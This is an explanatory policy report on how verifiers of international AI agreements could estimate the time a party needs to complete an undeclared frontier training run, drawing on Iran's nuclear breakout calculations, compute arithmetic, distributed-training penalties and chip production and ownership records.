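# How Fast Could an Undeclared AI Training Run Finish? Estimates from Verified Compute, Chip Supply and Energy Data

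## What it means to estimate the time to an undeclared run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Many chips work in parallel for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit its data. Several proposals for international agreements would forbid runs above a stated size, or confine them to data centers that other parties can check. Whoever verifies such an agreement has to estimate, from what inspectors and analysts have checked so far, how soon a party could finish a forbidden run that it never reported. The estimate is a number of days or months with a range around it, and governments would use it to judge whether they could notice a violation and respond before the run ended.

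In 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to pace frontier AI, and the AI Futures Project published "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China pause development under mutual inspection. Critics of such proposals object that a government that restrains its own firms may lose its lead to a foreign program. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that mutual restraint answers this objection only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances.

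### Compute, chips and declarations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are operations on decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

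AI chips perform these operations. Owners hold chips of many types, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where a chip that computes twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The H100's peak speed is close to 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

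Compute appeals to verifiers because they can count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the reasons: frontier training requires it, large data centers are easy to see, nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy data or an algorithm, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

Declared compute consists of the chips and data centers that their owner has reported to the other parties. It becomes verified compute only when another party has checked that it exists and what it does. A declared facility can remain unverified for a long time. In June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors were due there on the day airstrikes on Iran began, and they had to cancel. More than a year later the agency still did not know the plant's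 exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Even a confirmed count of chips does not show what the chips are doing. In its *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favors a halt, says that after states find the data centers able to host large runs, they must separately establish that no such run is going on inside, for instance by requiring logs of chip activity. An undeclared training run could therefore use declared chips in a building known to every party, or hidden chips that appear in no declaration. Erben and colleagues also distinguish a developer who understates the size of a reported run from one who reports no run at all. Without a report, the verifier has no figure to test against other evidence and has to work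 out what the party could have done with the chips it might own.

### How breakout time worked for Iran

Nuclear analysts calculate a similar quantity called breakout time, which is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural 0.7 percent to about 90 percent. The conventional amount for one weapon is around 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

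Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, set out the calculation in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal. Enriching enough natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran had about 9,000 working first-generation centrifuges, each able to produce at most one unit a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 of a year, or between six and seven months. But Iran also held tons of uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent, and starting from that stock cut the time to three months. If Iran had also switched on another 9,000 idle centrifuges, the time would have fallen to four to six weeks.

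American negotiators had instructions to push breakout time to one year and hold it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, did this by limiting Iran to enriching with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and keeping 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Heinonen's division, applied to 5,060 machines, gives almost exactly a year, before any adjustment for the small stockpile (which shortens it) or for machines that perform below their best (which lengthens it). The agreement does not explicitly mandate the one-year timeline, according to an earlier edition of a Congressional Research Service report. The United States chose a year because it considered that enough time to organize a diplomatic or military response, according to a separate study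 from the Washington Institute.

The one-year estimate, the best-known number in the debate over the Iran deal, covered breakout in the narrow sense, a dash at declared facilities in breach of the rules. Specialists call the other route sneak-out, a secret program at hidden facilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) thought breakout unlikely because Iran could expect inspectors to catch it quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) notes that the estimate did not completely measure Iran's potential to produce weapons because it left out any covert program, although American officials had judged covert facilities the more likely choice. The estimate was still useful to them. A State Department official called the concept a metric for quantifying negotiating goals, which is a more modest use than predicting when a bomb might appear.

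Breakout time measures a country's capacity, not its intent. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) lists this limitation first. Iran expanded its enrichment after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and by March 2022 a State Department official estimated that it could produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon in as little as one week. In 2025, American intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building a weapon.

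### The basic equation

The calculation for a training run has the same shape. Erben and colleagues give training compute as the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the duration of the run and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Solving for duration, and adding the time needed before the run can start, gives:

**time = preparation + required compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)**

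or, in symbols,

**T = P + C / (N × H × U)**

Required compute, C, is the FLOP needed to train a model of a stated capability with the methods of a stated date. C corresponds to Heinonen's 5,000 units of enrichment work, N to the number of centrifuges, and H × U to the work each centrifuge does in a year. If N is in H100e, H is the speed of an H100. Utilization, U, is usually between 20 and 60 percent in language-model training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. The second term can vary by a factor of three across that range.

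Preparation, P, covers whatever the party still has to do before training begins, which can include acquiring chips, building and powering a data center, and getting the software running. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, gives about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far and 12 months for the fastest planned build at the gigawatt scale. A party skips nearly all of this work if it diverts a working data center or if its hidden site was ready before monitoring began. A verifier who adds a year for construction assumes that neither applies.

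### Three meanings of "how fast"

People who ask how fast a violation could happen may have any of three durations in mind, and the answers can differ by months.

Minimum run time is the shortest time in which a given stock of chips could supply the required compute. It is only the second term of the equation. The draft treaty puts a run of 10²² FLOP on 16 H100s at around one week, which is right if the chips run at about half their peak speed in a fast 8-bit number format. In the 16-bit format, at 40 percent utilization, the same run takes about 18 days.

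Time to capability is longer because it includes research, experiments and failed runs, and ends only when a project has a model that can do what the agreement was meant to prevent. Gan models a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. Working at full speed, this follower needs 12 months to draw level, since most of its early progress came from picking up the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain as it catches up. (Gan took both figures from a published scenario and does not offer them as estimates of any real country.) The nuclear case has a similar difference between the two times. In spring 2022, American officials spoke of one week for the uranium and about a year for the remaining steps to a weapon.

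Warning time is the time between the detection of a violation and the completion of the run. If a run takes 100 days and the other parties discover it on day 70, they have 30 days of warning. Writers on Iran often confused warning time with breakout time. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), for example, described the deal's value as "at least one year's warning (so-called breakout time)". A one-year breakout time gives a year's warning only if someone detects the violation on the first day. Writing for the Washington Institute, Heinonen estimated that inspectors would need perhaps two weeks to detect a violation that Iran made no effort to conceal. If Iran tried to conceal it, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and clarifications would take another month. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed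 and colleagues (2024) ask for "early" warning signs, meaning signs detected before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. A long run helps meet that standard only to the extent that detection is quick.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The case for borrowing from arms control is that each field depends on a scarce input, fissile material for nuclear weapons and compute chips for AI. The forum essay *If you can't trust then verify* argues that a verifier who tracks these inputs accounts for most of the risk. Both are physical quantities, and anyone can check the division that uses them.

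Physics keeps the uranium needed for a first bomb within fairly narrow limits, so an analyst can use the same 25 kilograms year after year. But the compute needed for a training run falls as training methods improve, so an estimate for AI goes out of date even if nobody acquires another chip. Nuclear estimates can also change with experience. Experienced states build warheads from less material, and the Congressional Research Service reports that even a full Iranian return to the deal's limits would have left breakout below a year, because Iran had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges. In AI, though, such improvement is normal, and the number of chips grows as well. With compute doubling every six months, Gan's follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause and only 5.74 months two years in. These figures are again the outputs of a scenario, but the equation itself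 implies that a larger N means a smaller T.

Chips also have ordinary uses, and an owner can switch chips that run commercial AI services to training a forbidden model by changing the software. Civilian uranium is harder to divert because fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, against about 90 percent in a weapon. The Iran deal could therefore permit a civilian program and still keep its material some distance from weapons grade. An agreement that lets commercial AI services continue leaves their chips in place, and in a breakout the N of the equation could be a large part of the declared fleet, with P close to zero. Verifying how declared chips are used therefore matters as much as counting them.

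An undeclared training run also differs from building a bomb in what the violator has at the end. The Arms Control Association argues that a single untested bomb has limited military value. A country that wanted several would need more material and time, during which others might notice. A trained model is a file, so after one completed run its owner can operate as many copies as its chips allow.

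### A lower bound on time needs an upper bound on chips

A verifier wants to be able to state that no forbidden run could finish before a certain date. Because this is a lower bound on time, the verifier chooses the inputs that give the earliest finish: the shortest credible preparation, the smallest compute that might suffice, the highest speed and utilization, and the largest number of chips. Nuclear estimates often rest on similar worst cases, yet they still vary widely. In June 2020, published estimates for Iran ranged from three to six months, partly because outsiders had little data on how its newer centrifuges performed.

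Technical evidence does not determine how pessimistic an estimate should be. In the 1963 test-ban talks, according to an article in War on the Rocks, each side's demand on inspections reflected a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty its government should accept. The talks never produced a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive verification.

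Counting declared chips establishes only the minimum number a party owns. Suppose inspectors count 20,000 H100e in a party's declared data centers, and a forbidden run on those chips would take 100 days. If the party has another 20,000 that it never declared, and can use all of them together, the run takes 50 days. With another 80,000, it takes 20. Inspectors cannot rule out either case by counting the declared chips, however carefully they do it. Heinonen identified the same gap in the evidence on Iran, where the IAEA had not yet received permission to verify that the country's declarations were complete. To set a minimum for T, the verifier needs a maximum for N that includes undeclared chips. That requires evidence about chips no inspector has seen, beginning with how many the factories made and who bought them.

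## From a number of chips to a number of days

Suppose for now that the verifier knows how many chips a party owns, both declared and undeclared. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization it supplies about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. Dividing the compute a run requires by that figure gives the size of the run in chip-days, and dividing the chip-days by the number of chips gives the minimum run time.

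In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI put the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and considered it the largest to date. A run of that size would take 14.5 million chip-days, or 145 days on 100,000 H100e.

Anyone can check a figure for training compute if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text used. Size is counted in parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to run the model forward and about four more to work out how to adjust it. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations (FLOP). The figure for Grok 4 is an outsider's estimate.

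The table applies the division to three sizes of training run, assuming 40 percent utilization, 16-bit format, all chips at one site and no failures.

| Required compute | H100 chip-days | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | 290,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, estimated) | 14.5 million | 4 years | 145 days | 29 days |
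| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (assumed, not an estimate of any model) | 145 million | 40 years | 4 years | 289 days |

The bottom row is an assumption based on a trend. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts growth in the compute of the largest runs at 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would arrive about a year and a half later, around the end of 2026. The middle row is also dated, since the trend alone would put the largest run of October 2026 near 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even as the frontier advances, a verifier needs the row for the capability that the agreement forbids. That capability takes less compute as training methods improve, so the relevant row moves up the table. If the verifier picks too large a run, the estimated finish date will be too late.

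### Number format and utilization

The H100 computes about twice as fast in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit numbers, so a run done entirely in 8-bit format could halve every time in the table, cutting the 145 days to 72. Real runs gain somewhat less because some steps need the higher precision, but a lower bound on time must be based on the full 8-bit speed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, would require a developer to count either the actual operations, in whatever format the run used, or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Without such a rule, a developer could count two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation and report half the compute.

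Analysts choose different values for utilization and seldom defend them at length. Epoch AI used 30 percent in its study of Grok-scale and larger runs. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 40 percent. The MIRI draft uses 50 percent, together with 8-bit numbers, and describes the combination as realistic but optimistic. The 145-day run, which assumes 40 percent, would take 193 days at 30 percent and 116 days at 50 percent.

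The two inputs are also linked. A chip that does arithmetic twice as fast still fetches data from memory at the old speed, so it probably spends more of its time waiting, and its utilization falls. A verifier who assumes both 8-bit speed and 60 percent utilization, the top of the usual range, gets 48 days for the same run. Hardly any real run would finish that quickly, but the figure is a safe lower bound.

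Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that Microsoft's existing Fairwater site in Atlanta can perform about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, assuming 8-bit training at 30 percent utilization. At that speed, the site could supply Grok 4's training compute in 19 days. Those assumptions imply that the site has about 500,000 H100e, for which the table gives 29 days. Both estimates are reasonable, but the second is about 50 percent longer because it assumes a different numerical precision and utilization, neither of which an outsider can observe.

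Berg and Ho's paper has a similar spread. They asked how large a run the United States could complete in 100 days by the end of 2027 if it pooled its chips in a national project. They calculated 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from a budget of 244 billion dollars a year, and around 3 × 10²⁹ from a projected stock of 27 million H100e. They treated the two results as roughly in agreement, which is reasonable for a forecast of scale. But if a verifier's estimate of a run's duration were uncertain by the same factor of 2.5, the run could take, say, two months or five.

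### Failures, memory and the limits of adding chips

Large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from faults in the chips or their memory. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite this record to explain why failures waste so much time. In a conventional run, every chip has to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one faulty device stalls them all. To limit the delay, operators save the model's state often, keep spare machines ready and restart runs automatically.

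If chips fail at the same rate in larger clusters, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. If each interruption stopped the run for ten minutes, a third of the time would be lost. Ten minutes is only an illustration, and a good operations team may lose much less. The table's times don't account for failures, so they are too short in this respect, which is acceptable for a lower bound.

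A training run needs enough chips to hold the model in memory, however fast the chips are. In a common training setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, including the records that the training algorithm keeps. A model of Llama 3's size therefore needs 6.5 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of 80 H100s, even before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. A total in H100e doesn't reflect this requirement because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. A stock of chips with little memory or slow connections would train more slowly than its H100e total suggests. The MIRI draft still uses the unit, on the ground that other properties matter less than operations per second, but its limit on cluster size applies to total memory as well as speed.

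The division also fails when there are too many chips for the run. Training is a series of updates, each starting from the result of the one before. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the same number of updates would have to complete each one in a fifth of a second to finish in the 14 hours that the table gives for 500,000 H100e. In that time, each chip would have to process about 126 tokens and exchange results with all the others, and most of the time would go on communication. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the extra tokens add little to what the model learns.

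So 14 hours is too short for that run, perhaps by a lot. Large runs are less constrained. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data begins to limit training at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, four times the largest run in the table. A party in a great hurry would reach the limit with a smaller run, since the same updates have to fit into fewer days. Adding chips therefore shortens a run less and less. Ignoring this can only make a verifier's estimated finish date too early.

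### The growing share of reinforcement learning

The arithmetic so far covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Generating the attempts takes a third of the operations but more than a third of the time. A model writes one token after another, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so they spend far more time reading memory than calculating. Epoch AI notes that generating the attempts takes more chip-hours than the backward pass of training, although the backward pass involves twice as many operations. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project in which Prime Intellect applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter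 model, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training.

Text generation lowers average utilization and lengthens the run. Suppose half of a run's FLOP came from text generation at 10 percent utilization, while the other half stayed at 40 percent. The run would take two and a half times as long, or about a year instead of 145 days. The 10 percent figure is invented for this example, and developers have strong commercial reasons to raise utilization during generation because they also generate text for paying customers.

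Reinforcement learning also shortens the time when a party already has a trained model, because the party can skip pretraining and use compute only to improve that model. This could take a small fraction of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting the calculation from zero in such a case makes the estimated finish too late, and this may be the largest of the errors discussed in this section.

### Sixteen chips in a draft treaty

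The MIRI draft uses the equation to set its limits, choosing a number of chips that would make training take a long time. A party would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared and monitored facility. Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Above that, the developer would submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run before it began. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. In mid-2025, MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models already trained above 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty could not recall the published ones, because anyone can download them.

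MIRI chose 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) and partly because of how long a training run would take on them.

| Limit in the draft | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilization (MIRI's assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: monitoring begins | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP: ban on further training of older models | 6 months | 73 days |
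| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

MIRI concludes that the owner of an unmonitored cluster could easily reach the monitoring threshold but would find the banned size "somewhat impractical". Two years is a weaker barrier than five, but MIRI was right to publish the shorter figure because a limit has to hold against a competent violator. The limit on retraining an existing model, in the middle row, gives the least protection, since on MIRI's assumptions an owner of 16 chips could exceed it in under three months. The draft allows the cluster limit to be lowered later, for example to eight H100e, which would double every duration in the table.

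These times all apply to one small cluster. A party with 1,000 undeclared H100e working together would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days at 40 percent utilization, and a party with 100,000 would pass it in seven hours. The low threshold therefore protects the agreement only to the extent that inspectors can detect sites with clusters much larger than 16 chips.

Inspectors can also start with the size of a banned run and calculate the chip-hours it would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that a data center keep a register of what its chips do, that verifiers check the entries, and that the operator then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 H100-hours and a run of Grok 4's size takes 350 million, so inspectors can tolerate more gaps in the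 register when the banned size is higher.

### Chips spread over distant sites

Everything above assumes that the chips work as one cluster. If a party's chips are in several places, they have to exchange results over long distances, which slows training. How much it slows depends mainly on the connection between the sites.

Large developers already split training across buildings and sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the developers of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 used several data centers, though the distances between them are not public. NVIDIA has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. These companies use several sites mainly to get more electricity, because several sites can draw on more of the grid than one can.

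Epoch AI calculated how much a training run would slow down if it were split among distant sites linked by dedicated fiber. Its example is a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's, on 23 sites in the eastern United States linked by 4,800 kilometers of cable. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own part of the data, and all sites combine their results after every update. The run makes 1.8 million updates in 100 days, so each takes just under five seconds. Light travels the full length of the network in 24 milliseconds. Sending the data takes longer, but with enough cable capacity the exchange would fit into a quarter of a second, so the run would last at most 5 percent longer than on a single site. The network would cost about 410 million dollars, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

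That result is calculated, and nobody has measured it at such a scale. But the calculation is unfavorable to the method, because it assumes that the chips stand idle during every exchange and that the whole run is pretraining. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because the sites that generate attempts need only a recent copy of the model, which can be a few updates old.

#### Training over the internet

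The public internet is far slower. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over such connections, with a full exchange after every update, would take 5,000 years. Developers avoid this by letting each participant train alone for many steps before comparing results, and by compressing what they send. But machines still lose some time waiting, and the model learns less from each operation because the separate copies diverge between exchanges.

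Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s. The machines alternated between computing for about 38 minutes and exchanging results for seven, so the run took about 18 percent longer than it would have without the pauses.

Avraham and colleagues measured a larger loss on much worse hardware. In July 2026 they reported on Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters trained over the internet for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, its utilization was about 22 percent, compared with 34 percent for the cluster. The model's quality stayed close to that of a reference run in a data center, so nearly all of the loss was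 in speed.

Other experiments isolate the loss in learning. Epoch AI reports, from work by Charles and colleagues (2025), that splitting a run over eight participants had the same effect as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in participants has the same effect, a run would take 2.25 times the compute with 64 participants and six times with 10,000. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it extends a trend from eight participants to more than a thousand times as many.

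Applied to the run of 145 days on 100,000 H100e, these penalties give the following times.

| Evidence | Factor | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 23 sites on dedicated fiber (Epoch AI, calculated) | at most 1.05 | 152 days |
| INTELLECT-1, time spent waiting (measured) | 1.18 | 171 days |
| Loss in learning with 8 participants (measured) | 1.5 | 217 days |
| Pluralis-8B, loss in speed (measured) | 1.6 | 230 days |
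| Loss in learning with 10,000 participants (extrapolated) | 6 | 2.4 years |

A loss in speed and a loss in learning can occur together, and the factors then multiply. With factors of 1.6 and 1.5, the run would take 345 days. But each factor comes from particular hardware and a particular method, and none comes from a run anywhere near frontier size.

#### How large these runs have been

The largest internet-based run of 2025 was probably Nous Research's Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters that had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, by the time other researchers tested it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and claims the record for a run spread over the globe. Each participant was expected to provide at least eight B200s, a newer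 Nvidia chip, and participants exchanged heavily compressed results only once every 30 steps.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Consilience scored 24 percent, about what guessing would give. Covenant-72B scored 67 percent, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, a Meta model of similar size trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, but it did slightly worse than that model on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't measure the penalty for training over the internet. It does show that a model trained this way can perform about as well as a centrally trained model of similar size from an earlier generation.

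Covenant-72B still used about a thousand times less compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks this gap has more to do with who owns the chips than with technical limits. It found no bandwidth limit that would stop much larger runs, but expects these projects to stay behind the frontier this decade because small companies and volunteers cannot gather enough chips. That constraint would not apply to a government, which would already own the chips.

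#### Whether the penalty can bound the time

Proposals that monitor only large clusters need to account for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, whistleblowing and limits on the memory and compute of clusters.

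When estimating time, a verifier cannot safely count on any significant delay if dedicated fiber could connect the sites, because 5 percent is smaller than the error in any other input. If the verifier can rule out such links, measurements support a factor of about 1.5, though better methods could reduce it. The factor of six should not be used in a lower bound, because it is extrapolated and applies only to a party whose chips are scattered over thousands of locations.

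A party can also offset the penalty with more chips. At the efficiency that Avraham and colleagues measured, 160,000 scattered H100e would finish a run of Grok 4's size in 145 days, the same time as 100,000 at one site.

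## How many chips could be missing from production and sales records

The arithmetic so far took the number of chips as given. To estimate how many exist that no inspector has seen, a verifier has to work from the factories forward, with a simple balance:

**hidden stock = chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped**

Worldwide, the balance is the number of chips that no party declared. For a single party, the verifier also adds imports and subtracts exports.

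Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, is a small example. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI thinks some of these may have gone to China, and its calculations allow for any number from zero to all 50,000.

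To be safe, a verifier would start from the highest credible production figure and subtract only chips that inspectors have verified or that are confirmed destroyed. No agreement yet requires anyone to declare chips, so researchers use estimates of who owns them instead.

### What the factories made

An AI chip combines a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory and an advanced package that joins them. Few companies can supply these parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists TSMC as the source of almost all advanced processors and most of the packaging, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three memory makers, and ASML as the supplier of the lithography machines that advanced factories need. An inspector could count the parts produced at each step, and the counts should roughly agree, because a processor can't be used for training without memory and a package.

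The best parts to count are the scarcest ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited chip output in 2025. An inspector who counted only processors that year might have overestimated the number of finished chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would need to be so large and complex. They argue that if tracking failed, the parties could still halt production, since only a handful of plants are involved.

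Public estimates of production rely on indirect evidence rather than data from the plants. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, using remarks in earnings reports, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed figures that allow a rare check on the result. By October 2025, he said, the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

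The Blackwell shortfall is 460,000 chips. Each has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the shortfall is more than a million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI judged the totals close enough and left the difference unresolved. That is reasonable when studying the industry, but a verifier looking for hidden chips would have to resolve the difference.

Estimates for other makers have moved further. Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after finding volumes that Amazon had disclosed (*Changelog*, 2026). On expert advice, it also raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36 percent, although the number of chips rose by only 5 percent. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90 percent intervals is about twice the lower end. Much of this error comes from inferring shipments from financial data. A verifier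 with access to the shipping records of TSMC and the memory makers should be able to count chips much more accurately.

Scrapped chips are a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI assumes a chip lasts three to six years, but it does not subtract retired chips from the stock because sales have grown so fast that most of the stock is new. Retirements will matter more as today's chips age. If an owner reports that 50,000 old chips were scrapped and nobody can confirm it, the verifier has to leave them in the hidden stock.

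#### Chinese production

China's own chips are harder to count. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, does not publish its volumes, so Epoch AI combines figures from outside analysts. TSMC's records also don't cover all of Huawei's supply. Grunewald and Fist (2025) note in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that Huawei's chips came from both TSMC, which was under investigation for its role, and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

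Huawei's shipments are small in global terms but matter a great deal in a balance for China. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts them at 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the world total. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million H100e to Chinese owners through official channels. About 400,000 of these came from Nvidia, and most of the other 700,000 are presumably Huawei's. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.5. If the 700,000 figure is too low by that much, China could have another 350,000 H100e that would not appear in any foreign company's accounts.

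Only inspection inside China could establish how many chips are missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt a rule from the MIRI draft treaty that any factory inspectors cannot track must stop production. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the main difficulty with Chinese factories.

### Chips traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million had other or unknown owners.

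The "chips" in these estimates are H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data equates 1 million H100e with about 5 percent of the total, which puts the total near 20 million H100e. This figure is not comparable with a count of physical devices. A hundred thousand Blackwells count as 250,000 H100e, while an H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, counts as much less than one. China imported almost 18 billion dollars' worth of H20s before the United States restricted them. At about 12,000 dollars each, that is 1.5 million chips, but only 220,000 H100e.

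The total is for the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, also gives roughly 20 million H100e sold by then, but estimates that only 16 million were operating, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and use. The difference of 4 million is larger than the entire category of other and unknown owners. On that assumption, these chips were on their way to a data center or waiting there to be installed. Anyone reconciling chip records on a given day would have to account for them.

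The stock has also grown since. Voronoi's figures imply that all makers together shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Even if sales had stayed at that level, the stock would have passed 33 million H100e by the end of September 2026.

#### What "traced" means

The 15.7 million H100e appear to belong to seven companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data gives xAI about 550,000 and the cloud company CoreWeave about 850,000, which brings the total to 15.7 million.

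For the five largest owners, Epoch AI relied mainly on analysts' estimates of each one's share of Nvidia's revenue, and checked the result against their capital spending. A verifier can use this kind of tracing to learn roughly who bought the chips, but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities in Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers hold only 15 percent of the stock, partly because the catalog leaves out smaller sites.

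Untraced chips are not necessarily hidden. The 3.36 million are what remained after Epoch AI assigned chips to the owners whose holdings it could estimate. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the likely owners of the remainder as dozens of smaller cloud companies, computing projects backed by governments outside the United States, firms that buy their own machines, and scientific laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Most of these owners operate openly and would probably declare their chips if a law required it.

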